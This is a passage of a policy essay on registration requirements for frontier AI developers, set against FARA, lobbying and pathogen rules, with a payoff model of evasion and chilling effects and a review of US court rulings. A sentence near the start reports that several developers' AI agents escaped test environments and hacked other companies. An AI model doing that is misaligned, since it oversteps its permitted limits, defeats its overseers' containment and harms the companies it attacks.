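# Registration Requirements for AI Developers: Compliance, Evasion and Chilling Effects

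## What registration schemes are and how they go wrong

A registration regime is a legal duty to identify oneself, and usually some activity, to a public authority that keeps a list. American governments have long put such duties on lobbyists, people who work for foreign interests and laboratories that hold dangerous germs, and have now begun to put them on companies that build the largest artificial intelligence models. New York was the first state to do so, through its RAISE Act. From 1 January 2027, a "large frontier developer", roughly a high-revenue company that has trained one of the biggest models, may not build or run such a model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new state office. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three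 contacts for officials. A company that fails to file risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* has since created a duty in almost the same words, with the same starting date, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a national version. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the New York office had opened registration by mid-November.

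The argument for such a list is that outsiders have trouble telling who is building what. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), co-written by staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is out, and that models can spread quickly. A regulator who does not know which companies are training such models cannot ask about their tests or contact them when something goes wrong. New York's legislators made a more modest case in the findings of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which say that the major developers already publish safety documents voluntarily but that not all of them give consistent or sufficient information. Shortly after several developers' AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked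 other companies, Governor Kathy Hochul called the law necessary "to ensure technological progress does not come at our own peril" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A White House official replied that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation, an objection that does not necessarily apply to a single federal register.

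### Registration, licensing and reporting

Registration only gives notice. A lobbyist who registers as the agent of a foreign government has told the Justice Department about the work and can then proceed. Under section 612(d) of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act* reproduces, a filing does not indicate that the Attorney General has judged its merits.

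Licensing requires people or companies to get permission before they act, and the authority may refuse. For example, a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States must first persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to allow it.

Reporting is a duty to hand over information about particular events or activities, whether or not anyone keeps a list of the people who do them. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies training models above a certain size to tell the federal government about the training and their safety tests.

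The names legislators choose are a poor guide to what kind of scheme a law creates. New York's rule resembles licensing because a developer may not operate without filing a statement. But it is a registration rule with a fine for not filing, since the section gives the office no stated power to reject a complete statement. The American programme for dangerous pathogens is called registration, but it is licensing because officials can refuse an applicant. The Foreign Agents Registration Act is mostly a notice scheme, except that an agent whose registration is late or deficient can lose the right to act until the fault is corrected.

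Refusing a licence stops the work, whereas registration lets it continue, though a person may decide that the paperwork, publicity and legal risk of filing incorrectly are reason enough to stop. Anderljung and colleagues separated registration from licensing for a similar reason. They proposed registration and reporting to give regulators visibility into AI development, and discussed licensing as one option for enforcing safety standards.

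### Three older schemes

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to counter foreign propaganda. It applies to an "agent of a foreign principal". A foreign principal can be a government or a political party, but also a foreign company, a foreign charity or almost any private person abroad. The agent is someone who acts at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control, and who does at least one of four things inside the United States:

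- engages in political activities for the principal
- works as its publicity agent, public relations counsel, information-service employee or political consultant
- collects or hands out money for it
- represents it before American officials

The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe what registration involves. The agent must file within ten days of agreeing to act and before starting work. The agent pays $305 per foreign principal at registration and again with each six-monthly supplement. Non-clerical employees who work on the account file their own short form. Registrants must label the material they distribute and keep their books open to inspectors until three years after the registration ends. The filings go into a searchable public database.

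The FARA Unit, in the Justice Department's National Security Division, runs the scheme but does not decide in advance who must register. Exemptions cover diplomats, ordinary commerce, humanitarian fundraising, scholarship and lawyers in court, among others. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that potential registrants judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. If the Unit disagrees, the person who claimed the exemption must prove that it applies. Someone in doubt can pay $96 for an advisory opinion, but only about a real arrangement, and the request must include names and contracts. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

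The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers paid lobbying of Congress and senior executive officials, mostly for private clients. The duty to register falls on lobbying firms and on organisations that employ their own lobbyists. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least a fifth of the time worked for that client, over three months, on lobbying. Under thresholds in force since January 2025, a firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter, and an organisation need not register if its in-house lobbying costs $16,000 or less a quarter. Other firms and organisations have 45 days to register with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, and must then report each quarter on the issues lobbied and the money involved. The Secretary and the Clerk refer unresolved failures to comply to the US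 Attorney for the District of Columbia, who can seek a civil fine of up to $200,000. A lobbyist who registers properly under the 1995 Act does not have to register under FARA, unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary of the work.

American rules on dangerous biology have two layers. The first, the Federal Select Agent Program, covers possession and took most of its present shape in 2002, after the anthrax letters. A laboratory that holds, uses or transfers a listed organism or toxin, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, which run the programme jointly. The FBI screens everyone who will have access, and a registration certificate lasts at most three years.

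The other layer covers the research itself. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. An experiment that makes a flu virus spread more easily between mammals, for example, could help people who plan vaccines but also someone planning an attack. Federal policies of 2012 and 2014 listed fifteen agents and toxins and seven kinds of worrying experimental effect. Scientists working with a listed agent had to submit the project to a review committee at their institution. If the committee found the work to be of concern, the institution notified the funding agency and drew up a plan to limit the risk. The White House science office issued a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered its replacement. An institution that ignores these policies can lose its federal research funding.

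### How a register fails

Evasion means not registering when the law clearly requires it, as when a public relations firm takes a foreign ministry's money to win over senators and never files. Avoidance is lawful: people change their conduct, size or structure so that the duty no longer applies, as when a developer ends a training run just short of the size at which registration begins. The two look the same from outside because both leave a name missing from the register, but they need very different remedies. Prosecutors can pursue evaders, while only a legislature or a rule-making agency can change the rules to cover avoiders.

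Some faults are in the wording of the law. Overbreadth means that a law covers much more conduct than its purpose needs. Under FARA, "political activities" include trying to influence any section of the American public on domestic or foreign policy. If a Canadian environmental charity asks an American supporter to hand out leaflets against a pipeline, the Act's wording may make the supporter a foreign agent, unless an exemption applies. Vagueness means that people cannot tell whether a law covers them. FARA covers people who act at the direction of somebody whom a foreign principal finances "in major part", and ICNL (2026), a group that advises nonprofits and campaigns for a narrower FARA, points out that Congress never defined the phrase. A nonprofit that gets a third of its budget from a foundation in Geneva has no threshold to compare that share with. A law can be overbroad without being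 vague, as a law requiring every blogger to register would be.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear a law's penalties, costs or stigma. For example, a charity might drop a joint campaign with a foreign partner to avoid being labelled a "foreign agent". ICNL lists several ways this could happen under FARA: legal fees, delay while an organisation consults its lawyers, employees reluctant to put their names on a government form, and danger to a foreign dissident whose dealings with the group would become public. These are reasons to expect a chilling effect, but ICNL gives no count of how many groups stopped any activity. A badly worded law may also have no chilling effect if nobody enforces it or has heard of it.

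Finally, a register can be useless even if everyone files. One cause is defensive filing, which means reporting far more than the law requires for fear of penalties. Banks work under know-your-customer rules, which require a seller to verify its customers' identities and sometimes to report them. A bank that reports every slightly odd payment protects itself but makes the few reports that matter harder to find. Another cause is that nobody checks the filings. The Justice Department warns that accepting a FARA filing does not mean it vouches for the accuracy of the contents.

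### Training compute and coverage thresholds

The new AI laws try to avoid the "major part" problem by using coverage thresholds, which are numerical levels, such as an amount of spending or computing power, above which a duty applies. The $3,500 a quarter in the lobbying rules is an example. The main threshold for AI is based on training compute.

A current AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the numbers to reduce that error. This process consists of multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of these operations. New York's threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of the Nvidia H100 that many companies used for training in 2023, would take about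 3,200 years to reach it. A hundred thousand such chips would take about twelve days if none was ever idle, and a good deal longer in practice.

In recent American laws and bills, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. New York's count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. A large frontier developer is a developer of a frontier model that also exceeds a financial threshold, which varies by law. In New York, the company and its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a start-up that spends billions of its investors' dollars on training but has almost no revenue does not have to file.

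Compute thresholds appeal to people who draft laws because a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training begins, whereas nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities. Anderljung and colleagues suggested compute as an initial way to identify potentially dangerous models, but noted that better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less of it. A fixed threshold can also cover many more models over time. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the 10^26 figure to Executive Order 14110. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing on the 2026 Illinois act, reports that only a handful of models exceed it now, but gives a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test would keep some of these models' developers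 off the list.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A register lists only the people who filed, not those who evaded the requirement, avoided it or gave up. This is the main reason it is hard to tell whether a registration scheme works.

Theory helps a little, because a model of the choice between filing, hiding and quitting yields testable predictions. Court rulings and official inquiries show how far a law's wording reaches and whether judges will tolerate that reach, though only in the disputes that someone brought. Auditors can check a sample of filings against the underlying records to measure how accurate and punctual registrants are, but they learn much less about people who never filed. To study those people, researchers can run an experiment or compare behaviour before and after a duty begins, preferably alongside a similar group not subject to the duty. Such a comparison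 can detect a drop in activity, but it may not distinguish a chilling effect from avoidance, or from evaders becoming harder to observe.

Studies of scientists working under the pathogen and dual-use rules reveal more about motives, because researchers can ask them which projects they dropped and why. However, scientists may blame a rule for a project that was already failing. The registers that China, the European Union and New York City keep for AI systems are the most relevant evidence, but also the newest. So far, researchers can use them to see who files and what the filings contain, but it is too early to learn much from them about accidents prevented or research abandoned.

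## Why people register, evade or give up: a simple model

Someone who suspects that a registration law applies to their work can register, continue without registering, change the work so that the law no longer applies, or stop. Evasion, avoidance and chilling effects all result from this choice. A simple model of the choice shows what pushes people towards each result, and why a change that fixes one problem can leave another in place.

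### Four options and their payoffs

Let B be the benefit of the activity to the person or organisation doing it. If they register, they keep B but face a compliance cost C (fees, lawyers and staff time) and the stigma S of appearing on the list, so their payoff is B − C − S.

Carrying on unregistered avoids both costs but risks a penalty, P. The penalty applies only if the law covers the activity and the authority finds out. If q is the chance that the law covers the activity and d is the chance of detection, the expected penalty is q·d·P and the payoff is B − q·d·P. People cannot be sure what a court would decide, so q is their own best guess.

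Redesigning the activity to fall outside the law sacrifices some of its value, L, and pays B − L. Stopping pays 0.

Suppose that C is 10, S is 15 and P is 400, and that everyone picks the option with the highest payoff. The numbers are illustrative and could be read as thousands of dollars. A small charity is planning a joint campaign with a foreign partner, and the campaign is worth 20 to it. Its lawyer puts the chance that the law covers the campaign at one in five. Because the charity advertises its partnerships, there is an even chance that officials would notice. Running the campaign without the partner would lose the charity 25, which is more than the campaign is worth.

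A public relations firm has a contract worth 100 with a foreign ministry. The law plainly covers the contract, so q is 1, but the firm works quietly and officials have only a 2% chance of finding out. Cutting the contract down to exempt work would cost the firm 60.

| Option | Payoff | Charity | Public relations firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | B − C − S | 20 − 10 − 15 = −5 | 100 − 10 − 15 = 75 |
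| Carry on unregistered | B − q·d·P | 20 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 400) = −20 | 100 − (1 × 0.02 × 400) = 92 |
| Redesign | B − L | 20 − 25 = −5 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The charity stops its campaign because every other option leaves it worse off than doing nothing, even though its own lawyer estimates an 80% chance that the law doesn't cover the campaign. The firm evades because it gets 92 by evading and 75 by registering.

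The value of the activity, B, affects whether people stop, but not whether they prefer hiding to registering. Someone whom the law clearly covers prefers hiding whenever d × P is smaller than C + S. B appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels out, so a lucrative contract is no more tempting to hide than a modest one. People stop when even the least burdensome way of continuing outweighs what the activity is worth to them. A registration law therefore tends to chill work that brings little reward to the people who do it, such as volunteering, unpaid advocacy or early-stage research, even though that work may be very valuable to others.

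### Which change cures which failure

Suppose the legislature renames the register so that it no longer calls anyone a foreign agent, and the stigma falls from 15 to 5. The charity now gets 5 from registering and goes ahead with its campaign. The firm would get 85 from registering, which is still less than 92, so it stays hidden. Even with no stigma, it would get only 90. Cutting the stigma therefore reduces chilling but does little about this kind of evasion. It also adds a charity to the register that probably had no need to be there, and if hundreds of others make the same choice, officials will have to find the ministry's agents among many harmless charities.

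A clearer definition works better for the charity. If new guidance lowers its estimate of q from 0.2 to 0.02, carrying on without registering pays 20 − (0.02 × 0.5 × 400) = 16, so it runs the campaign. Any q below 0.1 would have the same effect. If the guidance made clear that the law does cover the charity, it would still give up the campaign, because registering would pay −5. Its reason would then be the cost and stigma of registering rather than doubt about the law. A clearer definition would not change the firm's choice, because the firm already knew that the law covered it.

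Better detection would lead the firm to register once d × 400 exceeds 25, which means a chance of detection above 6.25%. At 10%, hiding pays the firm 60 and registering pays 75. A heavier penalty could also lead it to register, but if detection stayed at 2%, the penalty would have to exceed 1,250. The charity would face that penalty too, and would carry on only if it put q below about 0.03, instead of 0.1.

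In this example, the charity gives up and the firm evades because officials are 25 times as likely to notice the charity as the firm. If they had a 10% chance of noticing either, the charity would carry on, with a payoff of 12, and the firm would register. Any equal chance between 6.25% and 25% would have the same result. The charity might still be breaking the law without knowing it, but that gap in the register is less worrying than a hidden contract with a foreign government. An authority that finds its cases by reading charities' websites would frighten people who are open about what they do and miss those who aren't.

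Lawmakers can also make the penalty depend on intent, as FARA does by reserving prison for wilful violations. If the penalty for an honest mistake is 40 instead of 400, the charity's payoff from carrying on rises from −20 to 16. The firm knows it is covered, so it still faces the full 400.

### Three views of chilling

The model's account of the charity is close to the standard one among American lawyers, which comes from Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). He treated a chilling effect as a kind of deterrence. He called it benign when the law deters unlawful conduct, as intended, but the law also deters some people from lawful conduct, because courts make mistakes. Even someone who is sure of being in the right must, if rational, allow for the chance that a judge will disagree. So q never falls quite to zero, however well the legislature drafts the law.

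Being investigated costs money even for those who are cleared. Suppose the charity is certain it would be cleared, but an investigation would cost it 50 in legal fees. Its payoff from carrying on is 20 − (0.5 × 50) = −5, so it stops. Justice William Brennan made a similar point in the Supreme Court's 1964 libel ruling in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, writing that people with true criticisms of officials might keep quiet because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying.

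In *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* (2013), Kendrick accepted that laws can chill speech but doubted that courts can know when this has happened or what to do about it. She was writing about the many American rules that protect speech or not depending on the speaker's state of mind. For example, the law often protects a false statement about a public official if the speaker made it in good faith. The usual defence of such rules is that punishing every error would frighten people who have true things to say. The lower penalty for honest mistakes in the example above rests on the same idea.

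Kendrick objects that both halves of this argument depend on facts nobody can observe. To find a chilling effect, a court must know what people would have said under a different law. To choose a remedy, it must predict how they would respond to each option. In the model, the charity registers at a stigma of 9 and stops at a stigma of 11, and no court or legislature could measure stigma that finely. Kendrick expects judges to invoke such fears in ways that no one can reconcile, though she does not conclude that they should ignore a fear merely because they cannot measure it. *Chill*, a *Texas Law Review* article on the Supreme Court's free speech cases, reports that this inconsistency has occurred, but it proposes a defined test that would give claims of chilling more weight.

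Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that people often don't know what the law is and seldom weigh costs against benefits as deterrence theory assumes. He cites a review of many studies that found the deterrent effect of criminal penalties to be "modest to negligible". He also points to chilling where there is no legal threat, since people who learn about government surveillance become less willing to read legal material.

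Penney's alternative starts from the idea that people copy others when they are unsure. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light moved. The light was still, but in darkness it appears to move. People on their own gave widely different answers. In groups of three, answering aloud, they settled on similar ones, and they kept to the group's answer when Sherif later tested them alone. Penney thinks legal doubt works the same way. Most people believe that respectable citizens obey the law, so when they cannot tell whether something is allowed, they avoid it to be safe. He cites experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel which found that people rely more on social norms the more ambiguous a law is.

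Schauer and Penney agree that uncertainty causes chilling, but their accounts lead to different predictions about a register. If the legislature triples the penalty, Schauer's reasoning implies that more people will give up the activity, while Penney's implies that few will notice. Penney argues that a general statute has the weakest effect, surveillance a stronger one and a threat addressed to a particular person the strongest, and his own experiment supports this ordering. A letter from the FARA Unit to one named charity could therefore chill more than the Act itself does. Penney also gives far more weight to what other people are doing. In a line of work where everyone registers, newcomers will probably register too, but where nobody does, the same pressure to conform would lead them to evade.

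According to Chen's (2026) *Book review*, Penney's 2025 book names four causes of chilling, which are observation, uncertainty, personalisation and power. A public register involves observation by design, so people who register and carry on may still become more cautious in what they say or study, because they know that officials and journalists can look them up. The payoff model leaves out this effect.

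Which account fits better probably depends on who is deciding. A volunteer asked to hand out a foreign group's leaflets is unlikely to multiply probabilities, and will probably ask what others in the group are doing. A company with a legal department does something much closer to the calculation in the table. Most of the deterrence research Penney relies on concerns criminal law and individuals, and he acknowledges that researchers have tested civil liability less thoroughly. Schauer's account therefore fits large AI developers better.

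Kendrick's doubts are harder to set aside. By 2022 Penney thought a growing body of studies had settled that chilling effects exist, and most of those studies appeared after Kendrick wrote. But her point about remedies still holds. A legislature that knows personal threats chill more than statutes do still doesn't know how many abandoned projects a narrower definition would bring back.

### Clustering just below a threshold

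A numerical coverage threshold removes most of the doubt about q, but it also makes avoidance cheap for anyone slightly above the line.

Suppose again that registering costs 25 and that each unit of size a firm gives up costs it 5. A firm whose best size is three units above the largest exempt size, or limit, can shrink to the limit, losing 15 but saving 25. A firm ten units above would lose 50 by shrinking, so it stays large and registers. Every firm whose best size is between one and four units above the limit shrinks to it, so a plot of firm sizes will show a cluster at the limit and a gap just above it. A duty that grew gradually with size would not have this effect. If each unit above the limit added only 1 to the cost of complying, shrinking by one unit would save 1 and lose 5, so no firm would do it.

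French labour law is a good place to look for this pattern, because many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. They took a 1978 model by the economist Robert Lucas, in which better managers run larger firms, and added a cost that begins at 50 employees. They estimated that the cost needed to produce the distribution of firm sizes in the data was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

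The loss to the whole economy depends heavily on whether wages can fall. If they can, they drop until firms are willing to hire about as many people as before. If they cannot, some people lose their jobs. In a 2013 working paper that used data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1% of GDP if wages can fall and above 5% if they cannot. Workers lost most, large firms lost a little, and small firms gained.

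These estimates assume that firms really did stay small. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, argue that many firms instead under-reported their headcount. The sharp peak at 49 employees appears in tax documents, where employers report their own numbers. It disappeared when the economists counted employees from social security records, which are much harder to manipulate. Employers who under-declare can ignore the labour rules and face no substantial penalty. Comparisons of firms on either side of 50 employees suggested that the threshold has only limited effects on performance or growth.

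Garicano and colleagues read the peak as avoidance, with the model's payoff of B − L, when much of it was evasion with a tiny expected penalty. A firm that really stops at 49 employees produces less than it could, while one that has 55 and declares 49 produces as much as ever but denies its workers the consultation and profit-sharing that the law promised them. Smoothing the threshold could stop firms from shrinking, but it would do little about firms that lie. *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, an IPP policy brief on the same research, recommends more direct monitoring and caution about cost estimates that assume full compliance.

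Both kinds of clustering could happen around the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 could get below the threshold by cutting about a tenth of the compute, and might lose little if it also improved its data and algorithms. Developers also count their own operations, just as French employers count their own staff. The nearest equivalent to the social security records would be a count from a third party, such as the company that rented out the chips.

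The incentive is weaker than in France, though. Giving the New York office a list of names, owners and contacts costs very little compared with a training run of that size, so registration alone gives a developer little reason to shrink one. Clustering becomes more likely if legislators attach more expensive duties to the same threshold, because a developer weighs the loss from a smaller run against the cost of all the duties that begin there.

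### What the model leaves out

The model treats a firm as one person, but the people who decide for a firm do not bear all the consequences. The firm benefits from the contract, while much of the stigma falls on the employees named on FARA's short forms, so some may refuse the work even when registering would benefit the firm. Conversely, a manager who evades registration by hiding a contract may collect the bonus and change jobs before officials find out, leaving the firm to pay the penalty.

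Stigma also depends on who else registers, although the model takes it as given. If only lobbyists for dictatorships register, registering looks bad and ordinary firms stay away, which keeps it looking bad, but registering carries little stigma if everyone in the trade does it. The same law could lead to either pattern, and a few respected organisations that register early might decide which.

Registration can even improve a reputation, in which case S is negative. A reward of 3 is enough to make the public relations firm register, since registering would then yield 100 − 10 + 3 = 93, against 92 for hiding. A foreign ministry's publicist is unlikely to get such a reward, but an AI developer might, if customers or insurers prefer companies that have filed. For AI developers, reputation may matter more than the law's own penalty. A full year of New York's daily fines comes to $365,000, less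 than a thousandth of the revenue of any company large enough to owe them. One danger of rewarding registration is that a company could use its place on the register to suggest that officials had approved its models.

Finally, the model counts a redesign as a loss to the firm but does not cover whether the public loses too. That depends on why legislators set the threshold. If they chose 10^26 operations because they want fewer very large models, a developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 has done what they wanted, and no one needs to close the gap. If they chose it to find out who is building the most capable systems, the same developer is a problem, because its model may be almost as capable as a registered one and the authority has no record of it.

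## What courts and official rulings show about overbroad registration laws

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and, as the Supreme Court reads it, the freedom to join with others in a cause. A duty to register can burden either freedom, because people may have to identify themselves before they speak or reveal whom they work with. The Court asks how much the duty burdens speakers, what the government gains and whether a narrower rule would be enough. Its answers have shifted over eighty years, but it has never treated registration as forbidden in itself.

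### How the American test developed

A 1943 Texas law required paid union organisers to register with the state before recruiting members. Organisers had only to give their names, unions and credentials, and the Secretary of State then had to issue them a card. R. J. Thomas, the president of the United Auto Workers, went to Texas to challenge the law. A state court ordered him not to recruit without a card, but he gave a speech near Houston anyway, inviting everyone present to join a union and asking one man by name. The court sentenced him to three days in jail and a $100 fine.

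In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court overturned Thomas's sentence by five votes to four. The majority held that a state cannot make people register before they give a public speech for a lawful cause, even if the paperwork is light. Nobody had shown that organisers were keeping quiet, but Justice Wiley Rutledge reasoned that if speakers can praise unions freely but need a card to invite people to join one, they cannot know how listeners will take their words and will "hedge and trim". He accepted, though, that a state could require organisers to identify themselves once they began collecting money or subscriptions.

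In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a vague lobbying law by reading it narrowly. The Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946 applied to people who raised or spent money to influence legislation "directly or indirectly", which could cover almost any political campaign. Prosecutors had accused a group of campaigners on farm prices of failing to report money used for letters to Congress, and the trial judge had thrown out the charges because the law was too vague. The Supreme Court reinstated them, but held that the Act covered only people who took in money, had lobbying as a main purpose, and communicated directly with members of Congress. The majority said the danger that someone might still stay silent out of fear was too remote to matter.

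Justice Robert Jackson objected that the country now had an act quite unlike the one Congress had passed, and that ordinary people could understand it only by reading the Court's opinion. The narrower reading also made the Act easier to avoid, because a lobbyist who dealt with congressional staff, or who paid others to stir up public opinion, could argue that it no longer applied. Congress replaced the Act in 1995 with the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

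*NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) began with a registration law too. Alabama required companies from other states to register before doing business there, and in 1956 its attorney general sued the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, for not registering. The state then won a court order for the organisation's records. The NAACP offered to register and gave up the names of its officers and directors, but it refused to hand over a list of ordinary members, so a judge fined it $100,000.

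The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the fine. The NAACP had shown that some members lost their jobs and others faced threats of violence after their names became public, and Alabama did not dispute this. The justices also could not see how a membership list would help decide whether the organisation was doing business in the state. In the campaign finance case *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court turned this reasoning into a general test called exacting scrutiny, which requires a disclosure rule to have a substantial relation to an important government interest. A group that can show a reasonable probability of harassment can win an exemption.

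The Court was much less sympathetic to a complaint about stigma. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. The Justice Department had classified them as "political propaganda", a term FARA then used. Keene submitted a poll in which about half of the respondents said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate accused of showing such films.

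In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court let Keene sue because a poll showed that the label "political propaganda" could hurt him at an election, but it ruled against him five to three. The majority pointed out that the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) defined propaganda neutrally, so the term could cover accurate material, and that the government neither banned the films nor stopped Keene from explaining them to his audience. The trial judge had assumed that the label would put people off, but the majority wanted evidence, and the poll didn't show that fewer people would see the films. Congress removed "political propaganda" from FARA in 1995 but kept "foreign agent".

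*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) struck down a California donor-disclosure requirement, relying partly on evidence from a trial. California required charities that raised money there to register each year and to give the attorney general a tax form naming their largest donors. The state said it needed the forms to catch fraud. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but after the trial the district judge found no case in which having the form in advance had helped an investigation. The state had also promised confidentiality and then accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the forms online. Two conservative charities showed that their supporters had received threats.

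The Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down California's donor disclosure requirement for all charities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that exacting scrutiny also requires narrow tailoring, so a state cannot collect sensitive information from every charity just because it may one day need it from a few. The charities did not have to prove that most donors would be deterred, because an unnecessary risk of deterring them was enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, writing that many donors are happy to be known and that the Court had stopped requiring proof of harm. The ruling left the rest of California's charity registration in place. For anyone designing a register, the most useful lesson is probably that collecting records the state did not use was wasteful and also made the requirement harder to defend under the Constitution.

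### What FARA officials have told people to register

No court has fully applied that test to FARA, partly because prosecutors seldom used the law. The *Barry Essay Series* (2026) counts seven cases between 1966 and 2015. FARA's breadth is easier to see in the FARA Unit's advisory opinions, which the Justice Department publishes with the names removed.

The best known ruling is the Justice Department's *Advisory Opinion Pursuant to 28 C.F.R. § 5.2* (2019), addressed to the lawyer of an American foundation with sister organisations abroad. The foundation planned to prepare banners bearing the foreign groups' names for their members to carry at an event. The department replied that this alone would make the foundation a "publicity agent" under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, because the definition covers anyone who spreads visual information of any kind for a foreign principal. It also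 refused the religious exemption the foundation had hoped to use, because the foundation planned to arrange meetings with American officials, which counted as political activity even if members took part in their personal capacity.

Nick Robinson, a lawyer at ICNL, has made this letter the standard example of overreach. Robinson (2022) says in *Written Testimony of Nick Robinson* that the group was a church and the event was the March for Life, an anti-abortion rally in Washington. His criticism is right about the banners, but the planned meetings, some of which might have included foreign government officials, look much more like lobbying. The Unit also cleared part of the plan, saying that purely social events would not count as political and that the foundation could write about its foreign visitors on its own website if none of them had asked it to.

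The Justice Department's *Advisory Opinion Pursuant to 28 C.F.R. § 5.2* (2020) is harder to defend. An American environmental nonprofit had a grant from a foreign government agency to persuade companies to change how they bought natural resources from tropical countries. Its lawyer argued that the agency had no power to direct it and that it was not trying to change American policy. The department disagreed. It concluded that the nonprofit was an agent because the grant agreement obliged it to advance the foreign government's priorities on deforestation, and that its work was political because it was meant to influence a "section of the public", apparently the companies, in a way that served that government's policy. On that reasoning, a nonprofit could have to register for almost any foreign government grant that involves persuading Americans of something, even if it already had that goal.

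The recipient was very probably the National Wildlife Federation. The NonProfit Times' *More Foreign-Funded Nonprofits May Face Registration Under FARA* reported that the federation filed three months later and named Norway's aid agency as its foreign principal. According to the Charity & Security Network, the federation wrote in its filing that it did not believe it had to register and was doing so at the FARA Unit's direction. The usual failures, evasion and giving up, don't describe this case well, because the federation did neither but gave the public a record that it disputed itself.

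In other letters, the Justice Department decided that the recipient did not have to register. In March 2024 it reconsidered an opinion from six months earlier about a foreign grant and, after the recipient's lawyer explained the work, accepted that the recipient was exempt (Justice Department, 2024). ICNL's *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits* describes a June 2025 letter to a nonprofit whose foreign parent could replace its board. The Unit found that the nonprofit was an agent and engaged in several covered activities, but concluded that it did not have to register. The Act's definitions cover such groups and the exemptions excuse some of them, but only after they have paid a lawyer to make the argument. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* reports that more recent letters have continued to narrow the exemptions.

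### The proposed regulations

In January 2025, the Biden Justice Department proposed the first major revision of FARA's regulations in decades. The main dispute is over the exemption for activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest", which many nonprofits and companies rely on. *FARA Is a Catchall Statute* (Robinson, 2025) explains that a person would automatically lose the exemption if, for example, a foreign government influenced the activity or was its main beneficiary. Otherwise, the exemption would depend on an explicitly non-exhaustive list of factors, including how much influence foreign sources had and whether the public already knew of the relationship. The department declined to define "agent" more precisely because it thought advisory opinions were a better way to settle individual cases.

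ICNL's *Comments on Civil Liberties Concerns Created by Proposed Amendments to FARA's Regulations* (2025) applies the proposed wording to a panel discussion in Detroit. A Canadian official on the panel asks the head of an American nonprofit to explain US migration policy to the audience. By answering, the American informs the public about policy at a foreign official's request. The exemption would not apply because the official influenced the answer. The FARA Unit seems very unlikely to pursue such a case, but the nonprofit's lawyer could rely only on the Unit's restraint, since there would be no time to request an advisory opinion during the panel.

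The second Trump administration kept the proposal when it withdrew dozens of others in September 2025. According to Covington's *DOJ signals it will move forward with significant revisions to FARA regulations* (2026), the department announced in August 2026 that it was considering a final rule that would adopt "many, but not all" of the changes, and gave no date. It expected to expand exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use, but did not say the same of nonprofits, which had complained the loudest. In a February 2025 memorandum, Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, had limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

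### The Terry case and the argument for breadth

The prosecution of Sue Mi Terry became the best recent test of how far the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) reaches. A grand jury indicted Terry, a former CIA analyst and then a Korea specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, in July 2024 for failing to register as an agent of South Korea. Prosecutors alleged that she promoted South Korean positions in the media and passed on non-public information, and that South Korean intelligence officers rewarded her with luxury goods and money for her programme. She denied breaking the law.

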